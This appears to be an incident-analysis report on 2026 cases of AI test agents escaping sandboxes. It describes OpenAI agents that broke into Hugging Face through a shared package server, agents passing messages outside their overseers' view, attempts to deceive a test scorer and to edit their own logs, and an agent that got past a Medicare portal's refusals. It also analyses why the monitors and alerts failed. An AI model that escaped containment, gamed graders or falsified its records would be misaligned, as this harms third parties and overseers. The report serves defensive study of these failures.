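In the supplier payment case, adjusting the detector to catch this one email would achieve little, because a fraudster can reword it. The more important failure was that someone in finance could add an account based on an email. The company should confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number it already has, and the approval message should show both the old account and the new one. The assistant also shouldn't be able to save bank details to its memory, because the checks on incoming email don't cover what is stored there. In the Replit case, the equivalent fix is to prevent the agent from accessing the live database's credentials.

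Before deploying a change, the company should test it on the six frames and on a sample of genuine payments, including some to suppliers that really have changed banks. It can repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the harness or the rules. AI developers can use the ROGUE-AI replications in the same way, which cost between $0.54 and $47 for each model that Wang and colleagues tested.

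## What the records showed in real incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website during an internal test. In July, AI agents in another internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published accounts of both incidents describe agents trying to complete a task, not an outside attacker misleading them. Several parties held separate records of the Hugging Face incident, so readers can compare what each record could show.

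### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to measure the models' full capabilities. Capability constraints were supposed to make this safe. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but could download software from an internal package server.

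Many agents shared one login to that server. They exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although the test was meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

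The barrier to the internet and the separation between agents both depended on the package server, which made it a shared cause of failure. Messages between agents also had an effect similar to indirect prompt injection, except that other agents wrote the instructions and many of the readers had gone looking for help. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with that agent.

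According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified one private repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test.

### Alerts that did not stop the test

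OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the break-in.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | Alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | Staff rebuilt the server and removed the shared login from new runs; tests resumed on 7 July |
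| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders had enough information to see that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Detection and logging both worked, and the failure was in deciding how to respond.

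The July repair closed the routes OpenAI knew about. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. The repair fixed a software flaw but did not address the agents' persistent search for new ones.

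OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that examine agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. Staff paged about a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI claims the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this judgement in hindsight about a known incident, and the report gives no false-alarm rate.

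### What Hugging Face could establish

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort through its security data and connecting several of the resulting signals. By then it knew how the intruder had entered and that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know which model the system used or who was running it.

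In OpenAI's timeline, the first leak from a Hugging Face production worker was at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend delayed its response, although this isn't stated directly in the disclosure.

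On 27 July, the company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. An accompanying replay shows 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. According to the timeline's summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox on an outside cloud service and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own platform's logs to reconstruct these actions.

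Much of Hugging Face's evidence therefore came from logs on a machine that neither company ran. If the agents had erased those logs, Hugging Face would have had only the traces in its own systems. The agents had full control of the sandbox and could have falsified its logs, so it matters that they matched Hugging Face's own.

Even this record starts late, with its first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, more than 26 hours after the agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt server. It could not include the messages on OpenAI's package server or the warnings in May and June.

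Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. A company that plans to analyse logs this way should test a suitable model before it has an incident.

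### What only OpenAI's records could add

Neither company could identify the source of the attack from its own records alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. These matches connected the two investigations nine days after the break-in began.

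OpenAI's records also changed the explanation of the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred from the commands it recovered that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they were looking for a way to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

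The two accounts based on OpenAI's records do not fully agree. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's explanation fits better with the agents already having the answers, but it relies partly on their written reasoning, which is weak evidence of motive. The agents' messages to one another add some support for METR's explanation, since many of them discussed how to deceive the scorer.

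OpenAI's records also revealed a fault in the test. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. An investigator with only the victim's logs could not have found either pattern.

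The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents tried to edit or delete their own records, and some developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found successful cases in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the stored logs were unaltered but some of the commands in them were not the ones that ran. Recording each executed command separately, outside the agent's sandbox, would help to show whether the logged commands were the ones that ran.

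METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. Their data was missing a small part of the communication, and they mostly did not examine events before 7 July.

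OpenAI selected the data, though METR asked for more complete data during the investigation and received it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

### What outsiders recovered

*Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack*, an early search by an outside researcher, complained that companies had removed all traces of such attacks from the internet before announcing them, but many traces remained. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack* describes a public collection of statistics that had automatically captured some of the agents' programs. The collection also contained access keys, which the investigators worked with Hugging Face to remove.

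SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that a security company's monitoring system had retrieved 510 of the 544 files it listed from two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The files include the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen data. They cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, or roughly 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

Swarm traces published the largest collection in September, in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had stored pieces of their programs in public web links, each leading to the next. The investigators followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other pieces of content. They found evidence that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal messages and tried to delete traces of their work.

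Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched the findings of its own investigation, but it had not known about this list of links. The links had been public for more than two months and contained some of the company's access keys. Hugging Face had revoked those keys in July, which probably limited the harm.

The public files let people outside both companies check parts of the official accounts. However, a program that an agent stored in a link may never have run, and if it did, the stored copy doesn't show what happened. The 80,000 items also can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,613 actions, because the two totals count different things and many of the items are duplicates.

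Investigators also need to remove exposed credentials quickly, but doing so can destroy evidence. OpenAI says it both preserved and removed the agents' files on one outside service. A company can do both by copying such files before deleting them.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, refused some of its requests. The agent got around the restriction, read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

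Both OpenAI's limits on the agent and the website's restrictions failed. The government did not detect the agent's access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI said it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and test runs in response to the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). TechRadar gives the date as 11 August.

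| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers it | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
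| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 98 |

OpenAI therefore had a record of the access for almost eight weeks before anyone there recognised what it showed. A record only produces a warning if a person or a program examines it, and OpenAI was running tests on a very large scale. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of stored runs, according to its technical report. By then, its researchers knew what behaviour to look for and had improved their methods for finding it.

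A random check would probably not have found the Medicare session. It would have been more useful to search automatically for sessions in which an agent continued after a website refused access, although this would also have flagged many harmless retries.

How long OpenAI kept the data also mattered. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, the evidence from 18 June would have disappeared around 18 July, before the review began. The search prompted by the Hugging Face incident might then have missed the Medicare access.

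The next 30 days of delay came after the discovery. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the affected agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government could not begin checking its own logs until it knew about the access, and some of those logs might have been deleted in the meantime. By contrast, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, when the break-in was already public.

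OpenAI added to the delay by sending its five-paragraph notice to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day. After reading the email, Services Australia took four days to inform the Signals Directorate and another week to ask OpenAI for details.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Unusual outgoing traffic in July reportedly led to containment of the Institute's incident within an hour, whereas OpenAI staff took about five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July to begin stopping their test. But if the Institute's hour started with an alert, it doesn't include any earlier activity that nobody noticed.

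Staff can monitor outgoing traffic without understanding an agent's purpose, because any connection from a sandbox that should have none is suspicious.

According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. These dates don't show when Anthropic discovered the breaches, or whether it found them by reviewing stored transcripts. If it did, the case would resemble the Medicare one, in which a record existed long before anyone recognised its importance.

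### Comparing the incidents

The table covers the Hugging Face incident separately for each of the two companies, because they discovered it at different times and from different evidence.

| Incident | What failed | What worked or limited the harm | Records | Time to discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | Checks on datasets; limits between internal systems | Correlation of security signals | Its own logs and the agents' logs from an outside sandbox | About two days | Public disclosure on 16 July |
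| The same break-in, as seen by OpenAI | Sandbox limits; response to earlier alerts | Alert on 19 July; matching credentials | Transcripts, messages and server logs | Nine days | Told Hugging Face the same day |
| Medicare portal | Limits on the agent; website restrictions; detection | Unclear; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI's stored test activity | 54 days | 30 days after discovery |
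| UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Alert on outgoing traffic | Network traffic | Reportedly contained within an hour | Unclear |
| Anthropic's tests | Configuration of the tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public disclosure on 30 July |

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often each layer fails. A company has little reason to publish a report when a sandbox blocks an agent's first attempt to leave, and it can't report an escape that nobody notices. Delays in discovery are also known only for incidents that someone eventually discovered. The Medicare access might still be unknown if the Hugging Face break-in had not prompted a review.

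The companies involved wrote much of the evidence. OpenAI describes its own mistakes in detail, but it chose what to publish, and METR did not check its report. The best-supported findings appear in records held by different parties, such as the credentials that both companies found and the programs that outsiders recovered and Hugging Face recognised. No other party's records support OpenAI's claim that its new monitor would have caught the attack in time.

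In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing models with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards. It reports that using the instructions and harness from its public products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. That result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it is a good reason not to assume that an office assistant that reads emails and pays invoices would misbehave as often as the models in these tests.
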